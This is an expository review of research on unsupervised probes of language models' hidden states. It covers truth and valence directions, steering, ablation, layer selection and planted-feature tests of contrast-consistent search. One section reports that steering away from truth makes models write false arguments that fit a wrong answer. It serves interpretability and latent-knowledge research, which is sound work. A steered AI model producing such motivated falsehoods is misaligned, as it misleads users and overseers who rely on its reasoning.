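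Mistral-7B shows how this can happen. Only 51% of its answers were correct. If it had said "right" to about half the statements, it would have called the true statement wrong and the false one right in about 24% of all true-false pairs. Scores that perfectly separated its "right" answers from its "wrong" ones would misrank every such pair, so the AUROC for the truth could not exceed 0.76. The actual AUROC was 0.887, so the model must have given the same answer to at least 87 of the 100 statements. Its hidden states ranked the statements fairly well, but the cut-off between "right" and "wrong" was in the wrong place. The perfect AUROC for its own answers is also less impressive, because at most 13 answers differed from the rest.

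Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly reflects the model's internal confidence rather than external correctness. The table fits this reading if confidence means a graded leaning that determines the answer once it passes a threshold. A direction for the model's judgement can then be more accurate than the model's answers. The same explanation could apply to the contrast-pair directions that agreed with raters better than prompting did.

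### One axis or several overlapping axes

The study's main claim is that "good" and "true" share one axis, which Lu and colleagues call the valence-assent axis. They compared the axis for supporting value statements (the support axis) with the truth axis and with a valence axis, which they obtained by having the model classify 80 words as positive or negative. In Qwen2.5-14B, projections on the support axis correlated at 0.995 with projections on the truth axis and at 0.964 with projections on the valence axis. With a truth axis derived from 1,000 sums, such as "1+2=4", the correlation was 0.988. Across the eight models, support and truth projections on the alphabet task correlated at between 0.74 and 0.999.

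The axes themselves were less alike. The correlation between the entries of the support and truth axes, which is usually close to their cosine, ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 and was 0.64 in Qwen2.5-14B. For support and valence, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.68.

Projections can correlate almost perfectly along quite different directions when the texts form two well-separated clusters. Suppose the clusters are centred at +10 and −10 along a unit vector u, with noise of variance 1 in every direction. Score each text along u and along another unit vector v, whose cosine with u is 0.6. With t equal to +1 or −1 for the cluster, the scores are

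s₁ = 10t + e₁ and s₂ = 6t + e₂,

where the noise terms e₁ and e₂ have a covariance of 0.6. If the clusters are equally large, the scores have variances of 101 and 37 and a covariance of 60.6, so their correlation is

60.6 / √(101 × 37) = 0.99.

Even with a cosine of 0.3, the correlation would be 0.95. Nearly all of it comes from the gap between the clusters, which appears along both directions. Within either cluster, the correlation would be only 0.6. A better test of whether two axes are the same would therefore be to calculate the correlation separately for the statements the model called right and those it called wrong.

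The overlap is still substantial, since random directions would have a similarity close to zero. In Qwen2.5-14B, the similarity of 0.64 between support and truth is not far below the 0.76 between two formats of the same support question. The evidence favours heavily overlapping axes over a single axis.

The meaning of the common part is less clear. In every task, the favourable judgement went with a favourable answer, such as "support", "positive" or "right", so a direction for giving favourable answers could produce the overlap even if the model represented goodness and truth separately. Asking "Is this statement wrong?" would help distinguish these possibilities, because the correct answer would be "yes" for false statements and "no" for true ones. Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little influence when a question requires no stance, as in "3+8=?".

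### Steering answers and arguments

For steering, Lu and colleagues add a multiple of PC1 to the hidden state of every token at the chosen layer:

h ← h + aV.

Here V is the direction and a sets the steering strength. The experiments used the widest range of a in which the model's average support changed steadily in both answer formats. Choosing the range this way partly guarantees an effect on the value statements, so the other tasks are better tests. In all eight models, steering towards support also made ratings of news headlines more positive.

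The most specific test used pairs of words in a meaningless context. For 80 pairs with a positive and a negative word, such as "correct" and "incorrect", steering shifted the choice towards the positive word with a slope of 0.795. For 20 neutral pairs, such as "apple" and "banana", the slope was 0.03 and not statistically significant. Neither word in a neutral pair is favourable, so it is arbitrary which word's score is subtracted from the other's, and opposite effects on different pairs could cancel out. The result therefore rules out a strong general effect on neutral words, but not an effect on particular pairs.

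Steering also changed the model's written reasoning. In one task, the model compared the alphabetical order of two words and explained its reasoning before answering. When steering pushed it towards the wrong answer, it often wrote a false argument that fitted that answer. For example, it justified placing "ice" before "house" by claiming that "i" comes before "h". Each unit of steering away from the truth multiplied the odds of such an argument, relative to sound reasoning, by about 11. For 30 factual questions, the factor was about 19. Another language model classified the arguments, after its classifications closely matched those of two human experts on a sample of 120.

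The model also wrote arguments about 30 controversial claims, including conspiracy theories. 66.7% of its arguments were still sound under the strongest steering towards opposition, compared with 36.7% under the strongest steering towards support. The choice of claims may explain the difference, since it is easier to argue soundly against "Aliens have visited Earth" than for it.

Lu and colleagues call this effect the subordination of reasoning, meaning that the model builds an argument to fit its stance. But steering acts on the reasoning as well as the final answer, so there may be a simpler explanation: a push towards agreement makes the model accept the false premise without first settling on a conclusion.

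### Removing the direction from a judge

Maiya and colleagues tested ablation with the PC1 directions they had obtained from contrast pairs. After each layer and after the final normalisation, they replaced the last token's hidden state x with

x′ = x − ((x · p) / (p · p)) p,

where p is the direction. This sets the projection on p to zero. They then asked five Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to judge the answers in MT-Bench as before.

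Removing PC1 had little effect on the models' judgements, changing F1 by between −0.01 and 0.03. Removing the supervised direction had similarly small effects. The largest change, in Llama 3.1 70B, was an improvement. Maiya and colleagues took this as evidence that the models do not use these directions to evaluate text.

They suggest two explanations. A high-dimensional space may contain several good linear classifiers, and a probe finds only one of them. Or a model may use different features to assess an answer already in the text than to express its own. Their probes relied on a stated choice, while the ablation test required the model to make the choice itself.

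Ablation sometimes changes behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes removing one direction at all 80 layers of a model to reduce a response pattern called derailing. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. The direction therefore accounted for most of the derailing, but not all of it.

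### Why steering can work when ablation does nothing

Steering tests whether a direction can change the output, and ablation tests whether the output depends on that direction. If a model stores the same information in several places, steering one of them may change the answer, while ablating one leaves the others intact. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies features behind chat models' personas, uses steering instead of ablation for this reason. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it.

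But a successful steering test doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives the approximation

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d),

where C converts a hidden state into scores for the possible next tokens. If C(d) favours a particular token, adding d makes that token more likely whatever the model has worked out about the question. This explanation is less convincing for the support axis, because the same vector shifted choices between letters, numbers and words.

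Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a small example of why ablation can miss information. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the hidden state contain it twice:

h = (y, y).

Suppose a model's activation is (y, y), so that both coordinates hold the same value. A probe that uses the first coordinate is perfectly accurate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still recover y from the second. If the model uses the second coordinate, its answers don't change, even though it needs y. If it uses the first, its answers get worse, even though y is still available. Neither result shows whether the model needs y.

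Jiang therefore recommends fitting a new probe after each ablation. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, the new probe was about as accurate as the old one. Jiang then kept removing directions until linear probes did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. These models and tasks are far simpler than a chatbot judging text, but the lesson applies to any linear probe.

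### Twenty accurate probes and one difference of means

Earlier experiments with contrast-consistent search (CCS), the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, had found many directions that worked almost equally well. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) fitted 20 CCS probes in sequence, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Their accuracy declined only slightly. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, removing the first direction reduced CCS accuracy from 92% to 91%.

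Probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, a higher baseline than the roughly 60% for random directions on the pleasantness scenarios. Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%, so random directions may do worse on harder tasks.

Ablating one direction did remove the information. Roger computed this direction by subtracting the mean hidden state of false statements from that of true ones. After the ablation, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy.

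Jiang's example shows how both results can be true. The two coordinate axes of (y, y) are perpendicular, and each coordinate predicts y perfectly. But the difference between the class means points along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves (0, 0). The 20 probes probably each overlapped with the difference of means, so removing it disabled all of them at once.

In this example PC1 is also (1, 1), so ablating it would remove y completely. But if we add noise with variance 3 to the first coordinate only, PC1 tilts to about (0.96, 0.29), and a new probe would still be about 91% accurate after PC1 is ablated.

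If PC1 of the contrast pairs used by Maiya and colleagues mainly separates right stated answers from wrong ones, it should lie close to the difference between the mean activations for those answers. Ablating it, as they did, should then remove most of the information that linear probes can use at that token and layer. Duplicate copies of this information within the same hidden state therefore explain the lack of effect less well for PC1 than for the supervised probe. For PC1, it seems more plausible that the model assesses a stated answer differently from how it chooses one, but checking this would require refitting a probe after the ablation.

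### Steering and removal on the utility dataset

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* compared steering and removal for several directions in Llama-2-7b-chat. For steering, the researchers cut 500 scenarios short and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. In one example, somebody searches the couch cushions and finds a $20 bill with positive steering, or crumpled receipts and a lost earring with negative steering. The researchers then used a separate classifier to check whether the positively steered continuation had the more positive sentiment.

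Steering worked with most directions, including PC1 and the difference between "Love" and "Hate", and middle layers gave the best results. Logistic regression had classified the scenarios most accurately, but in later layers it steered significantly worse than the other methods. The researchers suspected that it relied on spurious correlations that help with classification but have little effect on the output. The sentiment classifier may also have given higher scores to positive wording, which makes the test weaker evidence about whether steering changed how good the events were.

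The removal test measured what information remained after the researchers ablated a direction, not how the model behaved. They trained a new classifier on scenarios they had not used to find the direction.

| Direction | Labels used to find it | Removal of information about pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | Yes | Good |
| PC1 of differences within the dataset's pairs | No, but it needs the pairs | Good |
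| PC1 of individual scenarios | No | Poor |
| Logistic regression | Yes | No visible effect |
| "Love" minus "Hate" | No | No visible effect |

The two versions of PC1 behave as the example with uneven noise predicts. Variation in topic tilts the PC1 of individual scenarios away from the difference of means, and pairing cancels much of that variation. A direction can therefore be accurate enough for steering but not for removal, because adding a vector works if it overlaps substantially with the right direction, while removing it leaves behind any part of the right direction that it misses.

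### Variance is not evidence of use

Logistic regression's weak steering resembles a result for ordinary linear regression. Emneby, Yocum and Allen note in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) that ordinary regression gives each principal component a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A component that barely varies can therefore get a large weight from a small chance covariance. Ridge regression adds a constant to the divisor, which limits these weights.

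They tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They took the hidden state for one person, replaced its value along a direction with the value for another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The error was 13.7 with the ordinary regression direction, the same as with no intervention. It fell to 7.1 with ridge regression and to 6.4 with a direction trained to change the prediction.

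The variances along these directions were 0.02, 3.8 and 8.3, so the two that worked had far more variance than the one that did not. But the variance along PC1 was 25,570, and the ridge direction had little overlap with PC1. PCA avoids the low-variance directions that distort ordinary regression, but it would not have found the ridge direction here either.

Truth can also account for little of the variance. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a direction found with labels accounted for about 1% of the variance in one task and 0.7% in another. The direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it accounted for about a third in both. PCA would have missed the direction found with labels in these tasks. The 26.3% that Lu and colleagues found therefore probably depends heavily on their prompt and their balanced set of statements.

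### A direction trained on the model's own ratings

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) trained a direction to affect the model's rating, rather than finding a direction first and then testing its effect. They studied five open models on tasks such as rating grammar, the similarity of two sentences and the helpfulness of a response. They paired prompts with opposite correct ratings and trained a single direction in one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, so that copying the value along that direction from one run into the other would also transfer the rating.

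Feldhus and colleagues used the model's own ratings, not human labels, as the training target. They also used the model to set the direction's sign, matching the direction to the average rating implied by the model's answer probabilities. This is another way to choose the sign, which PCA leaves undetermined, but it assumes that the model's ratings are better than chance.

In Gemma-3-12B, intervening along this direction changed the average rating by 0.4 to 0.5 points on two pairs of tasks, while ten random directions changed it by less than 0.01. A simpler method is to steer with differences of means at several components. With this method, vectors from a logical consistency task raised average similarity ratings from 3.44 to 4.61. Random vectors of the same length lowered them to between 1.80 and 2.21, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the increase.

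Feldhus and colleagues also ran PCA on the differences between paired hidden states. In Gemma-3-12B, the PC1 directions for grammar, logical consistency and sentence similarity were alike, which fits Maiya and colleagues' finding that directions were similar across datasets.

Steering was less successful across answer formats. Vectors from yes-or-no questions about sentence similarity did not reliably raise ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, whereas the A/B axis of Lu and colleagues did shift ratings on a 0-to-9 scale. This may be partly because Lu and colleagues chose a layer where the formats were similar and a steering range that had an effect in both. Feldhus and colleagues propose that the model first forms a judgement, then uses format-specific parts to convert it into an answer. This would also help explain why removing a direction tied to a stated answer has little effect on a judge's own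 choice.

When researchers disabled connections in the judging process one after another, accuracy typically held steady up to a point and then collapsed. We would expect this pattern if several routes carried the same judgement, and it shows why removing one direction is a weak test of whether a model uses a judgement.

They also compared the trained direction with human labels. The table gives Spearman correlations averaged over the five models.

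| Signal | Sentence similarity | Yelp star ratings | RewardBench preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely rating | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Average rating from the answer probabilities | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Supervised probe | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Direction trained on the model's own ratings | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The trained direction did about as well as the supervised probe on RewardBench and somewhat worse on the other two datasets. The average rating from the answer probabilities agreed with people better than the trained direction did in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The direction's causal effect on the model's ratings therefore didn't make it a better guide to human judgement. A direction trained to reproduce a model's ratings also reproduces many of the model's disagreements with people.

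## Comparisons across layers and token positions

Maiya and colleagues recorded hidden states at the last layer, on the token that states an answer, while Lu and colleagues used a middle layer and the token just before the answer. PC1 can track different things at different layers and token positions, even when the model and the texts are the same.

### How a feature becomes the most salient one

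Each layer adds two updates to a token's hidden state:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update.

The attention update brings information from other tokens into a token's state, and the feed-forward update depends only on that token's state. Because layers add to the state instead of replacing it, a feature from an early layer can persist while its share of the variance rises or falls.

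In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) studied eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained a map that predicts the next token from the hidden state. The directions these maps relied on changed in three phases. In roughly the first 20% of layers, the model builds up a set of candidate tokens. It narrows the set down over the next 59%. In the last 21%, large updates along a few directions write the winning token in a form the output step can read. The study used ordinary web pages, articles and code rather than judging tasks. But if the last phase works the same way when a model is about to give a verdict, the coming answer should account for much of the variance in late layers.

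We can extend the two-feature model to show how PCA behaves when a feature's strength grows gradually across layers. Suppose length has strength 2 at every layer, while pleasantness starts at zero and gains 1/8 per layer. The features are uncorrelated and evenly split, and the noise has variance 1. With unlimited data, the accuracies for pleasantness are as follows.

| Layer | Strength of pleasantness | Supervised probe | PC1 |
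|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 69% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 84% | 50% |
| 15 | 1.875 | 97% | 50% |
| 17 | 2.125 | 98% | 98% |
| 24 | 3.0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The supervised probe's accuracy improves smoothly across layers because the probe only requires pleasantness to be detectable. PC1's accuracy jumps from chance to 98% around layer 16, where pleasantness replaces length as the largest source of variance, although the hidden states hardly change there.

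*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured a real change of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, using labels. One direction separates true from false affirmative statements but reverses on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." A second, more general direction works for both. At layer 7, the first direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated.

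A probe trained on affirmative statements was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it systematically classified true statements as false. A layer sweep on affirmative statements alone would not have revealed this. The best depth also depended on the task. Truth became separable early for simple facts but much later for arithmetic and for counting items in a list.

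### The jump in PC1

Maiya and colleagues repeated their MT-Bench experiment at every layer of five Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Supervised probes improved smoothly and levelled off 40% to 50% of the way through. PC1 stayed at an F1 of roughly 0.5, then jumped to about 0.8 somewhere in the first half of the layers and stayed at that peak through the last layer. Within each model family, the jump came earlier in larger models.

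If each choice wins about half the comparisons, random guessing also gives an F1 of 0.5, so PC1 had little or no information about the raters' preferences before the jump. The supervised probes already detected some of this information before then.

Maiya and colleagues attribute the difference to salience, as in the two-feature example. They suggest that the judged feature becomes the most salient one earlier in larger models because these have more representational capacity. Alternatively, the competing feature may be weaker in larger models. The sweep doesn't show what PC1 tracked before the jump, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

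The results across layers support using the last layer, at least for comparisons in which the prompt has already stated an answer. A researcher who used an early layer would have concluded that PCA doesn't work on this task.

### The model's answer and the answer format

Lu and colleagues found that the correlation between PC1 scores and the model's final answer rose with depth and stayed high in the later layers, in both of their answer formats (A/B and 0 to 9). But the similarity between the PC1 vectors from the two formats peaked in the middle, at layer 28 of 48. Across their eight models, the layer they selected for high similarity was between 42% and 74% of the way through the model, with a mean of 59%.

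The first measure is biased towards layers close to the output, because the model computes its scores for "A" and "B" from the last hidden state. Statements that lead to different answers must therefore differ in that state. A high correlation in these layers may mean only that PC1 predicts which letter comes next.

The second measure is lower for directions tied to particular letters or digits, which could explain why it falls towards the final layers. It favours layers where the model has formed a judgement but not yet converted it into a specific answer. However, both formats used the same statements, so a direction for a statement's length or topic would also agree across them. Agreement alone therefore doesn't identify a judgement, but Lu and colleagues had separate evidence from the model's answers and from steering. They also noted that steering tended to work better at layers with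 high agreement in preliminary experiments, so agreement may not have been the only influence on their choice of layer.

A similar gap between judgement and answer appears in language models used as judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram copied hidden states from one run of a judge into another and recorded the earliest layer at which this reliably reversed the verdict. The median layer was 58% of the way through the model. They also applied the model's output step to earlier hidden states, a technique called the logit lens, and the final verdict became readable only about 91% of the way through. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, copying hidden states reversed the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the logit lens made it readable.

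The 58% is close to the 59% of Lu and colleagues, although the tasks and measures differ. When the judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed much later, between 90% and 100% of the model's depth. So a rule such as "use the layer 60% of the way through" may suit some judging tasks but miss the decision in others.

### Layers that match human ratings

In *Beyond the Surface*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers whose ratings best match human ratings. They asked models to rate single answers from 1 to 5. At each layer, they applied the output step to the hidden state and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. This method projects the hidden state onto directions the model already uses for the rating tokens, so it involves no PCA.

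In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which each have 32 layers, agreement with human ratings was highest at roughly layers 20 to 30. It was low or negative in the bottom layers and dropped at the top. Lai and colleagues suggest that the top layer mainly predicts the next token and loses finer distinctions between answers.

Maiya and colleagues found no such drop for PC1 in their sweep. The measure may be one reason, because their F1 score depends only on which of two texts ranks higher, whereas a rank correlation also depends on finer differences that may disappear near the output. The choice of token may be another, since their prompts had already stated the answer and the model no longer had to produce it.

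The best layers also varied between models and datasets. Lai and colleagues' method, LAGER, combines all the layers instead of picking one. It weights them either equally or with weights fitted to a small set of human ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings on Flask, a benchmark of rated answers, when the models scored answers without reasoning first.

| Model | Last layer only | All layers, equal weights | All layers, fitted weights |
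|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.239 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.579 | 0.572 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.577 | 0.591 | 0.596 |

The fitted weights did best in every row, but fitting them requires labels. Equal weights, which require none, helped one model a lot, made almost no difference to two and hurt the fourth, so averaging over layers is not a dependable way to avoid choosing a single layer. The fitted weights carried over from one benchmark to another, so one small set of ratings can be used for several tasks.

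### The answer token and the full stop

The choice of token can matter as much as the layer. Schouten and Bloem ran PCA on contrast-pair differences at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, once at the token that gives the answer and once at the full stop after it. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the last column for difference-relative contrast, their method that keeps only the consistency part of the variance.

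| Dataset | PC1, answer token | PC1, full stop | Best of the first five components, full stop | Difference-relative contrast, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 56 | 94 (PC4) | 93 |
| Cities | 99 | 51 | 97 (PC2) | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 53 | 92 (PC2) | 93 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 87 | 87 (PC1) | 89 |
| Spanish–English translation | 98 | 99 | 99 (PC1) | 99 |

In the first three datasets, PC1's accuracy fell almost to chance at the full stop, but the second or fourth component still contained the information about truth. CCS, which searches for consistent probabilities, also found it, with median accuracies of 92% to 98%.

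Schouten and Bloem think PC1 captured a direction with high overall variance. This matches the earlier example, in which PCA ranked irregular details above truth, while difference-relative contrast ranked them below it.

The answer token has an advantage because the two versions of a pair differ at that token. At the full stop, the token is the same in both versions, so any difference in activations must come from information that attention has carried over from earlier tokens. That information may include much besides truth. On SNLI, however, PC1 was slightly more accurate at the full stop (81% against 77%).

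Vicidomini argues that the full stop gives a more informative test than the last word. When a pair ends in "star" and "planet", the difference at the last word reflects both the model's judgement and the words themselves. Centring can remove a fixed contrast such as "Yes" and "No", but not contrasts that change from item to item. At layer 0, before the model has done any processing, a judgement should give an AUROC of 0.5, but reading at the last word gave an average of 0.534. Reading there also reduced the average gap in AUROC between a full supervised probe and the single axis from 0.094 to 0.016.

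Vicidomini takes the smaller gap as a sign that most of the single direction comes from the words themselves. An AUROC of 0.534 is close to chance, so word identity alone explains little of the high accuracy that probes reach in later layers. However, true endings are usually more expected than false ones, and a direction at the answer token could partly track how expected the ending is. Good results at both tokens are therefore better evidence than a good result at only one.

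### The best of 48 layers

A study can call its method unsupervised and still use labels to choose the layer. Setting the direction's sign takes one bit, while picking one of 48 layers can take up to 5.6 bits (log₂ 48). Though this is little information, the choice of layer can affect the result greatly, since moving past the jump raised F1 from 0.5 to 0.8.

Picking the layer with the strongest correlation inflates the result. Suppose 100 rated texts have ratings that are unrelated to the hidden states. The correlation at any one layer then has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A researcher who fixes the layer in advance and picks the better sign will get a correlation of 0.08 on average. Picking both the best of 48 independent layers and the better sign would give about 0.25. At a single layer fixed in advance, a correlation that large would have a p-value of about 0.01 and could be mistaken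 for a real effect.

A model's layers are not independent, because each one mostly passes on the state it received. If 48 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the best correlation would average about 0.18. In Vicidomini's test with meaningless labels, the best AUROC averaged 0.588. By a rough calculation, five to ten independent layers would produce the same excess over 0.5, which suggests that eight is roughly right.

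Choosing the best of several layers inflates a strong correlation less than a weak one. If eight independent layers all had a true correlation of 0.8, the highest correlation measured on 100 texts would average about 0.85. This effect can't explain most of the high correlations in studies of pleasantness, but it could easily account for a correlation of 0.2.

Published studies handle the choice in different ways:

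- *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the best accuracy of CCS over all layers and both signs. CCS was the rival method there, so this made the comparison stricter for the paper's own method. As an estimate of what CCS achieves without labels, though, the figures are too high. Even with this help, CCS reached only 53% on Alpaca, a dataset of preferences between answers.
- *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses labels openly. It takes the earliest of 32 layers with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data, which leaves the evaluation sets untouched.
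- *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a study of models' motives, fixed its range of layers in a pilot run and deposited it with the frozen code before the main experiment. Every chosen layer passed the same checks again on the new data.

Evaluating on separate data removes the inflation in scores, but the method is still supervised because the researcher used labels to choose which direction to keep. A fixed rule for choosing the layer avoids both problems, but no single depth works for every model. Vicidomini found that the best layer for truth ranged from block 10 of 28 to block 20 of 32 across 14 models.

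### Choosing a layer without ratings

Several criteria need no human ratings of the texts. Each can favour a layer for the wrong reason.

| Criterion | What it favours | What else can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the model's own answer | Late layers, where the answer is explicit | A direction for the answer token |
| Agreement across answer formats | Layers where PC1 doesn't depend on the format | Any property of the shared texts, such as length |
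| Stability across halves of the data | Layers with one dominant direction and enough texts | Any dominant feature |
| Gap between the first two eigenvalues | The same | The same |

Stability and the eigenvalue gap are closely related. If the top two eigenvalues are λ₁ and λ₂, and PCA uses n texts, sampling error tilts PC1 towards the second component by an angle whose standard deviation is approximately

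√(λ₁λ₂/n) / (λ₁ − λ₂) radians.

A small gap therefore makes PC1 unstable. In the example where pleasantness grows from layer to layer, the eigenvalues at layer 8 are 5 for length and 2 for pleasantness. With 200 texts in each half, the tilt is about 4 degrees, so the two halves would agree well. At layer 15 the eigenvalues are 5 and 4.5, and the tilt is about 40 degrees (the formula is rough at such large angles). At layer 24 they are 10 for pleasantness and 5 for length, and the tilt falls to about 6 degrees.

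Layers 8 and 24 would meet both criteria equally well, even though PC1 tracks length at layer 8 and pleasantness at layer 24. The criteria can still be used to detect the unstable layers between them. If stability falls and then recovers, PC1 may have switched from one feature to another, and the researcher should examine the texts that score highest and lowest on PC1 before and after the drop.

Splitting the data by source is a harder test than splitting it at random. Random halves have the same mix of lengths and topics, so a length direction will appear in both. Different datasets are less likely to share the same dominant surface feature. The first components from two lists of verbs in the study of moral norms passed this kind of test, with a correlation of 0.92. So did the PC1 directions that Maiya and colleagues fitted to summaries, stories and questions about events. Some of the agreement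 could still come from prompts that name the same criterion or use the same answer format.

For contrast pairs, the eigenvalues from difference-relative contrast are more informative than ordinary ones because they discount what the two versions share. Schouten and Bloem found that these eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was less reliable. As the COPA results showed, a second large eigenvalue can be a sign of a competing property, but a single large one doesn't identify the property the direction tracks. Schouten and Bloem computed the eigenvalues at only one layer, so their results don't establish that choosing the layer with the largest eigenvalue gap would find the best judgement direction.

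## Controlled experiments with planted features and unbalanced data

In ordinary texts, truth, sentiment, length and topic often vary together, so it is hard to know which of them a direction tracks. In a planted-feature experiment, the researcher adds a feature unrelated to the right answer, finds a direction without labels, and compares the direction's scores with both the feature and the right answer. For example, the researcher might take film reviews, half of them positive, and add the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. A direction that tracks only sentiment or only the added word will predict the other with about 50% accuracy.

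The word has to be random, because a direction that followed a word correlated with sentiment would predict sentiment too.

Other experiments leave the texts unchanged and vary how many have each answer, to test the prediction that class balance affects what PC1 tracks.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind used planted features in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They mainly tested CCS, but also ran PCA on the differences within contrast pairs. Each prompt contained a film review and a statement of its sentiment, which was "positive" in one version and "negative" in the other. They added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of both versions.

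In Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, PC1 classified sentiment well without the extra words. With them, its accuracy for sentiment fell to 50%, but it separated reviews with "Banana" from reviews with "Shed" well. The results of CCS varied with its starting point, and many of the 50 runs separated the two words perfectly. The hidden states still contained the sentiment. In a plot of the first three components, the reviews formed groups by word, and positive and negative reviews were still visibly separate within each group.

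A second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. PC1 tracked Alice's opinion instead of the review. A single mention of her opinion produced this effect in Chinchilla and in T5-11B, an older Google model. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

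PC1 did not always follow the planted feature. On DBpedia, a dataset in which the model chooses the topic of a passage, Chinchilla's PC1 followed the correct topic and PC2 followed the planted random word. The two-feature model allows either outcome, depending on which feature is stronger.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features besides truth would have the logical consistency that CCS searches for. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can have it. For example, a probe that depends only on the last word, and not on the review, can have the lowest possible loss. If the word is "Banana", the probe gives the "positive" version a probability of 1 and the "negative" version a probability of 0. If the word is "Shed", it does the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss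 is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero.

A second proof covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any other set of yes-or-no answers, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the two disagree. The consistency loss, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², becomes (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², which is equal. The confidence loss doesn't change either, if it treats probabilities near 1 the same as probabilities near 0. So every probe for truth has a counterpart with the same loss for any other feature.

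The proofs show that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that the search will find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the outcome depends on which feature is most prominent.

They also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. This supports Emmons's suggestion in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search (CCS)* (2023) that the consistency loss adds little. The support is limited, because any two methods will agree more often than independent ones if the same questions are difficult for both. Emmons also pointed to a method that looks for two separate clusters among the differences. It doesn't use the consistency loss either, and it averaged 69.8% in the original tests, close to CCS.

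### How a shared word survives subtraction

Subtracting one version of a pair from the other may not cancel "banana", even though the word appears in both. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues explain in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model can represent a combination of two features along a separate direction, so the effect of changing "positive" to "negative" may depend on the word that follows.

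Suppose the difference between the versions, measured along two directions perpendicular to truth, is (10, 3) when the prompt ends in "Banana" and (10, −3) when it ends in "Shed". Each word appears in half the prompts, so centring subtracts the mean difference, (10, 0). This leaves (0, 3) for "Banana" and (0, −3) for "Shed", which have a variance of 9. If truth contributes +2 or −2 to each difference, its variance is 4, so PC1 will track the word rather than truth.

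Alice's opinion can affect the differences more directly. Farquhar and colleagues note that the direction might represent only whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match, rather than her opinion. If the prompt says Alice thinks a review is positive, "I think it is positive" repeats her word, while "I think it is negative" does not. Whether the words match changes within every pair, as truth does, so subtraction does not remove it. Giving Alice's opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved this film", would help show whether PC1 tracks an opinion or a repeated word.

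### Opinions the prompt only implies

In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implicit. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice chose the topic of a passage. She answered correctly unless the passage was about a company, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. The contrast pair then completed "Alice says" with each of the two choices for a new passage. Farquhar and colleagues set the direction's sign using only passages about other topics, so a direction that tracked Alice's answers would be less than 50% accurate on passages about companies.

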